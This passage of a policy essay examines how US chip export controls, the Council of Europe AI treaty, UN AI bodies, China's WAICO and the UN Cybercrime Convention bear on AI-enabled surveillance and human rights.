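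Few chips were shipped at first, partly because Beijing also restricted them. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), China had approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent by August, but most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In mid-November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, Reuters, 2026).

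Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more computing power than roughly 760 H200s to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence or end the service. Citing the risk of smuggling, Washington also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned.

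The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia had long denied any smuggling, but on 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under US investigation. Huang said he learned of the investigation in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

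In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone. The committee is still investigating. It has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

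### Repression and capability as targets

Officials and journalists often treat all these measures as a single policy towards China, but their aims differ.

| Control | What it restricts | Main target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 listings | Most American goods for 28 named organisations | Repression in Xinjiang |
| Code of conduct | Dual-use goods for likely abusers anywhere | Repression |
| Pall Mall Process | Spyware and other hacking tools | Repression and threats to national security |
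| Chip controls | Advanced chips for Chinese companies in general | AI capability |

The 2019 listings and the chip controls have different aims. If China dismantled its surveillance system in Xinjiang and let inspectors confirm it, the United States would have no more reason for the listings, but it would keep the chip controls because the Chinese army could still use the chips. If China instead fell five years behind in frontier AI, the chip controls would have achieved their aim, but China would still be using Hikvision's cameras to watch Uyghurs.

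People confuse export controls on chips with those on surveillance tools partly because the same office in the Commerce Department runs both, often through the Entity List. The two sets of controls also affect some of the same companies. Surveillance accounted for 53.8 percent of AI applications in China in 2019, according to Feng and Xue, so almost any measure against Chinese AI at that time also affected surveillance.

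The H200 licences show why it matters whether a control targets chips or repression. Tencent sells censorship software to other companies, which would count against it under a control aimed at repression, but under the chip rules it could be allowed up to 100,000 H200s. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

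### The argument from a democratic lead

Some supporters believe that controls on capability also protect rights, because they keep democracies ahead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic laid out the full argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies should secure the supply of chips, build AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to the same resources. The coalition would then use its military strength and an offer to share AI's benefits to bring other countries to its side. One of his aims was to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries.

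The committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, made the case in more nationalist terms at the December hearing. He said there would be a winner in AI and that American technology must not help "those seeking to undermine freedoms here at home and across the globe" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

The argument needs four premises:

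1. Chip controls preserve a lead for the democracies.
2. The leader decides the terms on which the world uses AI.
3. The leading democracies will respect rights.
4. The damage to cooperation is acceptable.

### Whether the controls preserve a lead

Frontier AI needs enormous computing power, and American companies design the best chips, so controls should slow China down. The main objection is that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. The 2026 estimates put them a few percent behind on tests, or up to nine months behind. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Werbach notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu had all moved towards releasing their strongest models this way by late 2025.

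China might have caught up completely without the controls, so a small gap between American and Chinese AI doesn't prove that the controls failed. Smuggling weakens the controls, but it also suggests that the restricted chips make a difference, because people are willing to pay smugglers for them.

The longer-term effect is harder to judge. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, argues that the controls strengthened Beijing's determination not to depend on any foreign power for critical technology. Beijing's limits on the H200 support this, because they kept out chips that would have helped Chinese companies in the short term, while Chinese chipmakers took over much of the home market. The controls have probably preserved some American lead, but they may also shorten the time that China depends on American technology.

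Huang also wants an American lead but draws the opposite conclusion about chip sales. He wants the world to build its AI on American technology, with America getting the best chips first. In January, the Commerce Department gave a similar reason for allowing H200 exports. Kessler said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The dispute is over whether selling China chips to keep it dependent preserves an American lead better than refusing them to keep it behind.

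### What a lead can and can't decide

A nine-month lead over China in AI might decide a battle, where relative capability matters, but it would only briefly delay surveillance. Repression depends on how capable a government's AI is, even if a rival's is better. If an American company releases a model in January that can reliably pick out dissidents from their messages, and China is nine months behind, Chinese police will have one by October.

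Export controls on chips hardly delay facial recognition, because Chinese police were buying it long before 2022 and it needs little computing power. A large face recognition network uses about 24 billion operations to process one face, and about three times as many during training. Training it on 40 million pictures, twenty times each, takes about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. A frontier language model takes at least 10<sup>25</sup>, over 100,000 times as many. By this rough estimate, a single H200 chip could train the face recognition network in a few days.

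Reading messages takes more computing power, but still too little for chip controls to prevent it. Suppose police want a medium-sized language model to read 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) a day from each of a billion people. If the model needs 60 billion operations per token, the total is 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a day. About 1,700 H200 chips running at 40 percent of their maximum speed could do this. To stop it, controls would have to keep almost every advanced chip out of China, and even then Chinese chips could probably do the work.

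A lead could still let the United States set terms on rights for countries that need its chips, but only if it wants to. Washington announced no limits on surveillance for the Abu Dhabi campus, and American companies helped build the Golden Shield when the US lead over China was far larger. Buyers who dislike American terms also have an increasingly good alternative in open-weight Chinese models.

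### Whether the leaders will respect rights

Courts, elections and a free press restrain democratic governments. Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, and Amsterdam scrapped its biased fraud detector. No Chinese company could expect to win such a case against the army. These restraints are a strong reason to prefer American dominance if the only alternative is Chinese dominance.

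But the lead doesn't protect anyone unless those institutions keep working. The Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance and the legal gap for purchased data are reasons to doubt that they will. Werbach describes US immigration officers pushing to use facial recognition and generative AI, and efforts to combine data across federal agencies. He suggests that Washington and Beijing might work together against international limits on such uses. The spyware scandals in Poland, Hungary and Greece show that the problem extends beyond the United States.

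The argument that the free world's safety depends on winning the AI race can also weaken the rights it is meant to protect, because every privacy rule that slows an American company then looks like a danger to freedom. Amodei's position avoids this only because he also wants limits on what democracies do with AI.

### The cost to cooperation

China Focus argues that Beijing saw a choice between self-sufficiency and accepting American dominance indefinitely. A government in that position has good reason to expect its rival to exploit any advantage, and in a stag hunt that expectation is enough to make it drop its own safeguards. The timing of export controls can add to the distrust. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that the November 2026 rule came as Trump was preparing for talks with President Xi Jinping.

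However, the controls have not ruled out cooperation. In November 2024, two years after they began, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington can also offer to loosen the controls in negotiations. After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of H200 chips to China, and Reuters describes the resulting licences as an arrangement the two governments negotiated. Chips might also help inspectors check compliance with a future agreement.

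The controls are therefore probably worth their drawbacks to someone whose main concern is military security. They are harder to justify on grounds of rights, because they do little to limit surveillance in China. If Washington eases them again, it could refuse chips to companies that sell censorship or surveillance systems to the Chinese state. Beijing might reject that condition, but the condition would at least connect the controls to the rights their supporters say they protect.

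## The Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights

Export controls try to restrain a repressive government from outside, whereas governments that join a human rights treaty accept limits on themselves. The first binding treaty of this kind on AI is a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council is separate from the EU and has 46 member countries, all of which answer to the European Court of Human Rights. In the treaty's preamble, the signatories oppose the use of AI for "repressive purposes", including arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship. Two years after it opened for signature, the treaty was still not in force.

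### What parties must do

According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, the treaty is meant to make governments apply to AI the human rights they already recognise, from a system's design to its retirement. It creates no new rights. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to apply the existing ones, so a country whose laws already suffice can comply without passing new laws. Administrative guidance and other non-binding measures can also count, according to the report.

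The treaty's seven principles cover human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The drafters kept them general on purpose. The privacy article, for example, requires "effective guarantees and safeguards" for individuals but doesn't limit how long police may keep a scan of someone's face.

Other duties are more concrete:

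- Remedies. Governments must ensure that someone documents any system that could significantly affect human rights. Affected people must get enough information to contest a decision that AI made or "substantially informed", and must be able to complain to a competent authority.
- Notice. Where appropriate, people should learn that they are dealing with AI and not a human. A chatbot on a government website would probably qualify, but police need not give notice that would defeat the purpose of using the system.
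- Risk management. Parties must have measures to identify, reduce, monitor and document risks to human rights. Where appropriate, these include consulting the people affected and testing a system before its first use.
- Bans. Each party must assess whether to ban or suspend uses that it considers incompatible with human rights. The treaty has no list of forbidden uses, so a party may decide that it needs no bans.
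- Oversight. Each party must have at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to check compliance.

The duty to give people information addresses a problem like the one in Shanghai, where prosecutors told defendants what the 206 System recommended but not how accurate it was. However, each party decides what counts as a significant effect on rights and when AI has "substantially informed" a decision. Parties can also withhold information for reasons such as public order and security, within the limits of human rights law.

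The treaty provides for only light international supervision. Each party must report on its measures within two years of joining, and periodically after that, to the Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives with no fixed meeting schedule. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty and help governments settle disputes, but the treaty gives it no power to inspect an AI system, rule on an individual's complaint or impose a penalty.

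### Public bodies, companies and security agencies

Article 3 makes a party's duties depend on who uses the AI and for what.

| Activity | The party's duty |
| --- | --- |
| Public authorities, and companies acting for them | Apply the treaty |
| Other companies | Address the risks, by applying the treaty's duties or taking "other appropriate measures" |
| Protecting national security | None under this treaty, though other international law still applies |
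| Research on systems not yet available for use | None, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| National defence | None, because the subject is outside the treaty |

A government must declare which approach it will take to companies when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later. If a bank uses AI to refuse loans, for example, one country might give all rejected applicants a legal right to contest the decision, while another might encourage banks to follow a voluntary code. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, voluntary measures for companies are acceptable, but governments that start with them are expected to develop their approach over time.

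The national security exemption applies regardless of who does the work, so it also covers an intelligence agency's contractors. Governments accepted it on the understanding that exempt activities would comply with human rights law and respect democratic institutions. The explanatory report also limits the exemption to the part of an activity that concerns national security. The treaty still covers ordinary policing, including responses to public security threats, unless national security is at stake. But it doesn't say who decides whether national security is at stake, so the government that wants to use the system makes that decision first.

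### How governments bargained over the scope

The Council of Europe began studying a possible treaty in 2019 and moved to negotiations in 2022. The EU took part, as did eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers, but according to press reports in early 2023, the United States had persuaded the other governments to draft the treaty without them.

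The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. According to press reports from the final months of negotiations, the United States wanted the treaty to bind public authorities and let each government decide whether to include the private sector. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted companies covered from the start, as they were in the EU's own AI Act. Dozens of civil society groups urged negotiators to exempt neither companies nor national security.

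Governments did not agree on the treaty's text until late in the negotiations. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in July, combined provisionally agreed clauses with proposals from the chair. In the December draft, which the Council of Europe (2023) published before the last round of talks, governments still reserved their position on every provision. The final text was a compromise. It requires every party to address companies' use of AI, as the Commission wished, but lets each party choose how. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this treatment of public and private users makes sense only in light of where and how governments negotiated the treaty.

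Negotiators had little to bargain over on defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute already excludes it from the organisation's work. On national security, the United States and the EU's members had similar interests. EU governments had insisted on a national security exemption in the AI Act, and few would have wanted an international treaty to remove it.

### One ratification in two years

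A government that signs a treaty shows support for it, but takes on its duties only if it later ratifies and the treaty enters into force. At the 2024 signing ceremony, the Council of Europe's Secretary General hoped that ratifications would follow quickly, Eunews reported. By 23 October 2026, the Council of Europe treaty had 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

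To take effect, the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if the missing four had all arrived on the last day of 2026, it would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

The EU's way of joining the treaty makes the wait for ratifications longer. EU governments agreed in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that only the Union should become a party, because the treaty overlaps so much with EU law. That commits 27 countries but produces a single ratification. The three required ratifications by Council of Europe members must therefore come from the 19 members outside the EU, of which 15 have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland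 and Ukraine. Switzerland's government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but it doesn't plan to consult the public on the necessary legislation until spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence* by OFCOM, the Swiss communications office.

The EU also wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties. If all 20 other signatories ratified and had one vote each, the EU alone would have a majority. The other parties, who must agree to the voting rules by consensus, may object. If the EU doesn't get the 27 votes, the Commission is supposed to propose that its 27 member countries join individually.

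Only three signatories have made a declaration about companies:

| Signatory | Declaration on private companies |
| --- | --- |
| Norway | Will apply the treaty's duties to them |
| EU | Will apply the duties through the AI Act |
| Ukraine | Will take "other appropriate measures" |

The United States signed the treaty on the first day, under President Biden, without a declaration. The Trump administration has not ratified it, and the database shows no formal step to abandon it. Ratification looks unlikely, because the treaty requires measures to combat discrimination and overcome inequalities, and President Trump attacked Colorado in a December 2025 order for a law with a similar purpose. The federal government also has a task force for suing states over their AI laws, but if it used the treaty's special clause for federal countries, it would have to recommend some of the treaty's provisions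 to the states and encourage them to act.

### Facial recognition at a protest

Suppose the treaty is in force in a country where police point live facial recognition cameras at a demonstration. The software compares every face with a list of wanted people. It wrongly matches one demonstrator, Ana, to a man wanted for assault, and officers detain her for three hours. Another demonstrator, Ben, walks past the same camera and the software finds no match.

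Police are a public authority, so the treaty applies unless the government can show that national security is at stake. The country must have measures requiring police to assess the risks to privacy, assembly and equality, record them, and keep monitoring them. It should normally have had the system tested before use, and it must have considered whether to ban this kind of surveillance. But it could do all this and still allow the cameras. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI probably wouldn't help either demonstrator, because it concerns direct interaction with a system, and the explanatory report makes an exception for law enforcement.

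Ana has a fairly strong case. The software substantially informed the decision to detain her, so she should be able to get enough information to contest that decision, such as how the software produced the match and how often it makes mistakes. She can also complain to a competent authority. Ben's case is weaker because police made no decision about him. He could argue that scanning a whole crowd significantly affects freedom of assembly and that he should be able to contest the use of the system itself. But the treaty provides for this only "where relevant and appropriate", and his government decides when that condition is met.

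Neither can take the case to an international body under this treaty. If they live in a Council of Europe country and lose in its courts, they can go to the European Court of Human Rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights. In a similar case, *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court found violations of privacy and freedom of expression after Moscow police used facial recognition to find and arrest a man who had protested peacefully and alone on the metro. The judgment took almost four years, and Russia had left the court's system by then, but the man still received a binding ruling from international judges, which the AI treaty can't provide.

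### Purchased location data

Suppose an intelligence agency buys the location histories of millions of phones and uses AI to find people who visit certain mosques or attend political meetings. If the government says the purpose is to protect national security, it need not apply the treaty, so the agency has no duty under the treaty to assess the risks, document the system or answer complaints. If the agency belongs to the military and the work concerns defence, the treaty doesn't apply at all.

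The agency must still respect other human rights law. The Council of Europe's explanatory report restates the usual test for restricting rights, which mass profiling would probably fail. But the treaty adds nothing to help people find out about the programme, and most would never know the agency had their data.

Two parts of the operation could still fall within the treaty. If ordinary police used the agency's results to investigate thefts, they would have the same duties as in the protest case. The company that sold the data might have duties if it used AI to process the data for advertisers, though its government could have chosen to rely on voluntary measures.

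A European who suspected such a programme could turn to the European Court of Human Rights, which sometimes lets people challenge secret surveillance laws without proving that they were watched. An American has no comparable international court and would face the gap in American law that Anthropic tried to cover in its contract.

Convention 108+, another Council of Europe treaty, would help more because it updates an earlier agreement on personal data, covers security agencies and allows them only limited exceptions. It isn't in force either. In May 2026 it had 34 of the 38 ratifications it needed, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026).

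### Whether a weaker treaty can do more

Before anyone signed the treaty, critics had warned that its text was too weak. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, supported the idea of a treaty in 2022. *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (Cepeda and Cunha, 2026) notes that the Supervisor wanted it to strengthen fundamental rights and give strong safeguards to the people AI affects. In the 2022 opinion, the Supervisor also called for bans on the most dangerous uses of AI. By March 2024, shortly before the final round of negotiations, the Supervisor was warning that the draft was so general and declaratory that countries would apply it in different ways.

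Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who followed the negotiations for civil society, said at the signing that governments had watered down the treaty. She objected to the security exemption and the lighter treatment of companies. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, made a similar point in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. He cited Israel, which signed on the first day although the treaty would not affect its use of AI to choose targets in Gaza.

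Supporters reply that a modest treaty with many members can protect more people than a strict one with few. Cepeda and Cunha, who steered the treaty through the European Parliament, call it an international baseline. The EU loses nothing by joining, since the treaty allows parties to protect people more than it requires, and other countries may move closer to European standards. The Parliament approved joining in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

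The reply can be right, but only if the weaker treaty changes something in each country. A strict treaty that attracted only eight members but ended ten harmful practices in each would end 80 in total. A weaker treaty that ended three per member would end more once it had 27 members. But if members could comply without changing their laws, it would end none, however many joined.

Joining the treaty gives people in the EU little they did not already have, because EU governments decided to implement it "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. Switzerland is better evidence for the treaty's supporters. It has no general AI law, and officials are drafting rules on transparency, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment so that it can ratify. But the changes may be small. CMS's *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention* describes a minimal option that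 would bind the state more than companies, and the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) reports that a government advisory board has discussed codes of ethics and voluntary promises by industry.

A weak treaty can also be a first step. In 1985 governments agreed on a convention to protect the ozone layer that required no cuts in harmful chemicals. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts. The AI treaty's preamble likewise allows for "further instruments" on particular issues, which could include facial recognition. Strengthening the treaty itself would be harder, because an amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it. If many reluctant governments joined, they could keep the text weak, and the willing ones would need a separate agreement.

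So far, the compromise over companies has not worked. Negotiators weakened the text largely to keep the United States involved. The United States signed, but its next president has not followed up. The flexible wording may have made it easier for Canada and Japan to sign, but neither has ratified the treaty. Of the eleven outside states that helped negotiate it, six have not signed, including Australia and Mexico.

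### Whether the treaty eases competition

The treaty would do very little to relieve the pressure of an AI race, even if it entered into force. China took no part in the negotiations and can't join until the treaty is in force, and then only if the Council of Europe invites it with the agreement of every existing party. Russia, which the Council expelled in 2022, would need the same invitation. The treaty would therefore not reassure an American official who fears falling behind China, even if the United States ratified it.

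China's membership would not change this much, because the treaty leaves out defence, most research on unreleased systems and, if a government wishes, national security. Those are the areas where the two countries most fear each other. The parties also report on their own conduct, without inspections or penalties. A government that drops its safeguards therefore faces no reliable penalty that would change its choice in a prisoner's dilemma, except perhaps embarrassment when other governments read its report.

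The treaty could do more about competition among its own members. A Norwegian company that pays for impact assessments might worry less about British or Japanese competitors if they had the same duty. Britain and Japan would first have to ratify the treaty and choose binding rules for companies. Norway has promised to apply the treaty's duties to its companies without knowing whether either country will do the same.

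When a government wants surveillance for its own sake, the treaty works mainly through that country's courts and regulators. It could help an independent judge in Armenia or Uruguay stop a police programme that nobody had assessed. It would give much less protection under a government that controls its judges. Any party can also leave the treaty within about four months of giving notice.

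## United Nations forums and rival plans for global AI governance

China and Russia are outside the Council of Europe's AI treaty but belong to the United Nations. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies on AI, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a yearly meeting to discuss it.

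### The scientific panel

The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won a Nobel Peace Prize for defending free expression. China and the United States have two members each, and Russia and Iran have one each. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

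Members may describe what the evidence shows and where experts disagree, but they may not recommend policies. The General Assembly also barred both bodies from considering AI "for military purposes", which excludes the uses that give rival powers the most reason to fear each other. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the separate talks on autonomous weapons that governments have held for more than a decade. According to CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance*, those talks run by consensus, so major military powers can block any proposal.

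The military exclusion is narrower than the national security exemptions in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty. Police forces and civilian intelligence agencies are not military, so the panel can study how they use AI.

In its first report, published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations. It warned that people cannot get an effective remedy when nobody can explain how a system reached its decision, and that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". It also cited a study of 37 countries, which found that large language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, a sign that state media may be shaping the models through their training data.

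The panel wrote about all this very cautiously. Its two sections on human rights name no government that monitors its population, and neither discusses protest. The shorter section has more about children's rights than about everyone else's. Even when describing the 2024 phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice, the panel refers to him only as "a sitting Head of State". This caution probably helped 40 people from such different countries agree, but a lawyer challenging a particular police system would find little in the report to use.

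Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. He thinks this will make it harder for later policies to hold anyone responsible. But he praises one passage, which traces most harm to decisions about design and deployment.

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel needs both scientific independence and political legitimacy. The two can conflict, since naming a government's surveillance programme would show independence but could lose the panel that government's support. The panel may face an early test with a brief it is considering on AI in legal and judicial systems, a subject that would be hard to cover without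 discussing software like that used by Shanghai's prosecutors.

### The first Global Dialogue

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended the first dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Human rights was one of four themes, along with opportunities, access and safety. The co-chairs of each dialogue write a summary. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* says the summary has less political weight because governments do not negotiate it. The next dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

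Before the meeting, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked for an agenda grounded in international human rights law. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in that law, and the EU also wanted the dialogue to prepare institutions for surveillance risks, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*. But EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries. The statements of Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either.

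An omission from a short statement is weak evidence of what a government believes. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, and Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77. The joint statement is more revealing because it shows what a large bloc of democracies and autocracies could agree to put first. The three international lawyers who compared the statements think access to AI is the theme most likely to produce real commitments.

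The United States let the resolution creating the panel and the dialogue pass in August 2025. A month later at the UN, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* found that the United States was alone in pushing back there. A reasonable argument for the US position is that governments that censor their own citizens would help write the rules in a world body with the power to make them. The panel and the dialogue have no such power, so the objection applies to what they might become.

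Washington has been more willing to agree on AI in a forum that it led. On 2 September 2026, during the US presidency of the G20, the group's innovation ministers, including China's representatives, issued a joint statement on new technologies. The statement supports "pro-innovation" policy and workforce training. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents it as the beginnings of an answer to a new Chinese organisation.

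### China's action plan and the Shanghai organisation

China set out its approach in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and added detail in an action plan in July 2025. The plan's text, in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good". Its thirteen points include digital infrastructure, shared technical standards, safety and help for poorer countries. The plan consists of non-binding proposals.

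Beijing also proposed a permanent body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva dialogue closed, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will be based. They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to at least 34. The United States has not joined.

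WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. Members that lack their own AI industry could benefit from all three. Standards can also affect rights. For example, a common format for face data would make it easier for police in one country to search another's records. WAICO has not announced any such standard.

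The founding agreement promises a "people-centered approach" and support for the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Those purposes include promoting respect for human rights, so a member could cite them to oppose a surveillance project. But it is hard to see which member would, since Kazakhstan and Pakistan bought censorship equipment from the Chinese company Geedge, and Vietnam requires chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line.

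### What the texts say about rights

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-sponsored resolution on AI without a vote. It calls on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it is not binding. The other texts differ mainly in what they emphasise.

| Text | Development and sovereignty | Individual rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's 2023 initiative | Suppliers should respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws | Protects privacy and opposes discrimination |
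| China's 2025 action plan | AI as a public good, with respect for national sovereignty | Protects privacy and personal data |
| WAICO's published aims | Access to AI and shared standards | "People-centered", safe and fair AI |
| Group of 77 and China, July 2026 | Inclusion of developing countries | No mention of human rights, dignity or freedom |
| EU, July 2026 | Help for countries with less capacity | AI grounded in human rights law, with attention to surveillance |
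| General Assembly, March 2024 | AI for sustainable development | An end to systems that cannot comply with human rights law |

China's texts protect individuals mostly against companies and biased systems, and offer little to someone whose complaint is about the state. A foreign chatbot company that obeyed local law in China, as the 2023 initiative calls for, would have to censor criticism of the Communist Party. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* argues that China uses the word "sovereignty" to promote state control, and CIVICUS Lens argues that China's approach leaves no role for civil society.

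There is a serious case for the development view. Health and education are also human rights, under a separate UN covenant that China has ratified and the United States has not. AI that handles a language badly may endanger the people who speak it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A better model may matter more to a clinic in that region than a European rule on facial recognition.

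Poorer countries also complain, with good reason, that others make the decisions about AI. A UN advisory body reported in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. Chatham House notes that many governments depend on one of these two countries for the technology, so they put access to it ahead of rules. Their leaders can also point out that American companies helped build China's police systems.

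Defenders of civil liberties reply that people need free expression to get the benefits of development. If a health chatbot gives dangerous advice, people need to be able to report it publicly, and a government that has staked its reputation on the chatbot may not want them to. Governments accepted part of this argument in the 1993 Vienna Declaration, which 171 states adopted by consensus. It affirms a right to development but states that a lack of development cannot justify curtailing other human rights.

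Governments can invoke sovereignty against foreign powers or against their own citizens. A small country has good reason to object when a foreign company holds its medical records or a foreign government fakes videos of its candidates. Sovereignty is a poor defence when police arrest a local critic, because states gave up the right to treat such arrests as a purely domestic matter when they joined human rights treaties. Chinese texts rarely separate the two claims, which may help to explain why they attract both governments that want independence and governments that want to avoid outside scrutiny of how they treat their citizens.

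The dispute is also partly between governments and other groups. In the UN's consultations before the dialogue, governments prioritized building capacity, while most civil society groups, academics and companies prioritized safety, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to reach an agreement called the Manchester Compact. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November 2026, and his office published it under the title *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

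These subjects mostly concern AI that escapes control, and none of them directly limits surveillance or censorship. Governments can keep AI under human control and still use it for repression. For example, a police chief who personally approves every name on a list of dissidents has kept control of the software. China's Supreme People's Court already insists that AI may only assist judges. Independent checks could do more for individuals if the checkers had to examine the effects on privacy and could publish their findings.

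The G20 works by consensus, and its members include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. A rule on human control of AI has a fair chance there, because every government would suffer if it lost control of its own systems. A promise not to use AI against peaceful protesters would require some members to give up something they want.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Cooperation can also make repression easier. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, though not an AI treaty, would have governments collect and exchange messages and account records, which police can now search with language models. Russia, which had refused to join the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, led the campaign for a UN treaty. The General Assembly adopted the text in December 2024 without a vote.

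Members must outlaw hacking, online fraud, child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent. They must also empower their police to preserve and seize data. The most disputed duty is to give other members "the widest measure of mutual legal assistance" in gathering electronic evidence of any serious crime. A crime is serious if its maximum sentence is at least four years in prison, even if it doesn't involve a computer.

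Suppose country A punishes insults to its leader with up to five years in prison. Leyla, a critic of that leader, has fled to country B and writes under a false name on a website hosted in country C. A asks C for her real name, phone number and login locations. Five years is above the threshold, so C must help unless it has a ground for refusing. It has several:

- The insult is not a crime in C.
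- C has substantial grounds to believe that A wants to punish Leyla for her political opinions.
- Handing over the data would break C's own law.

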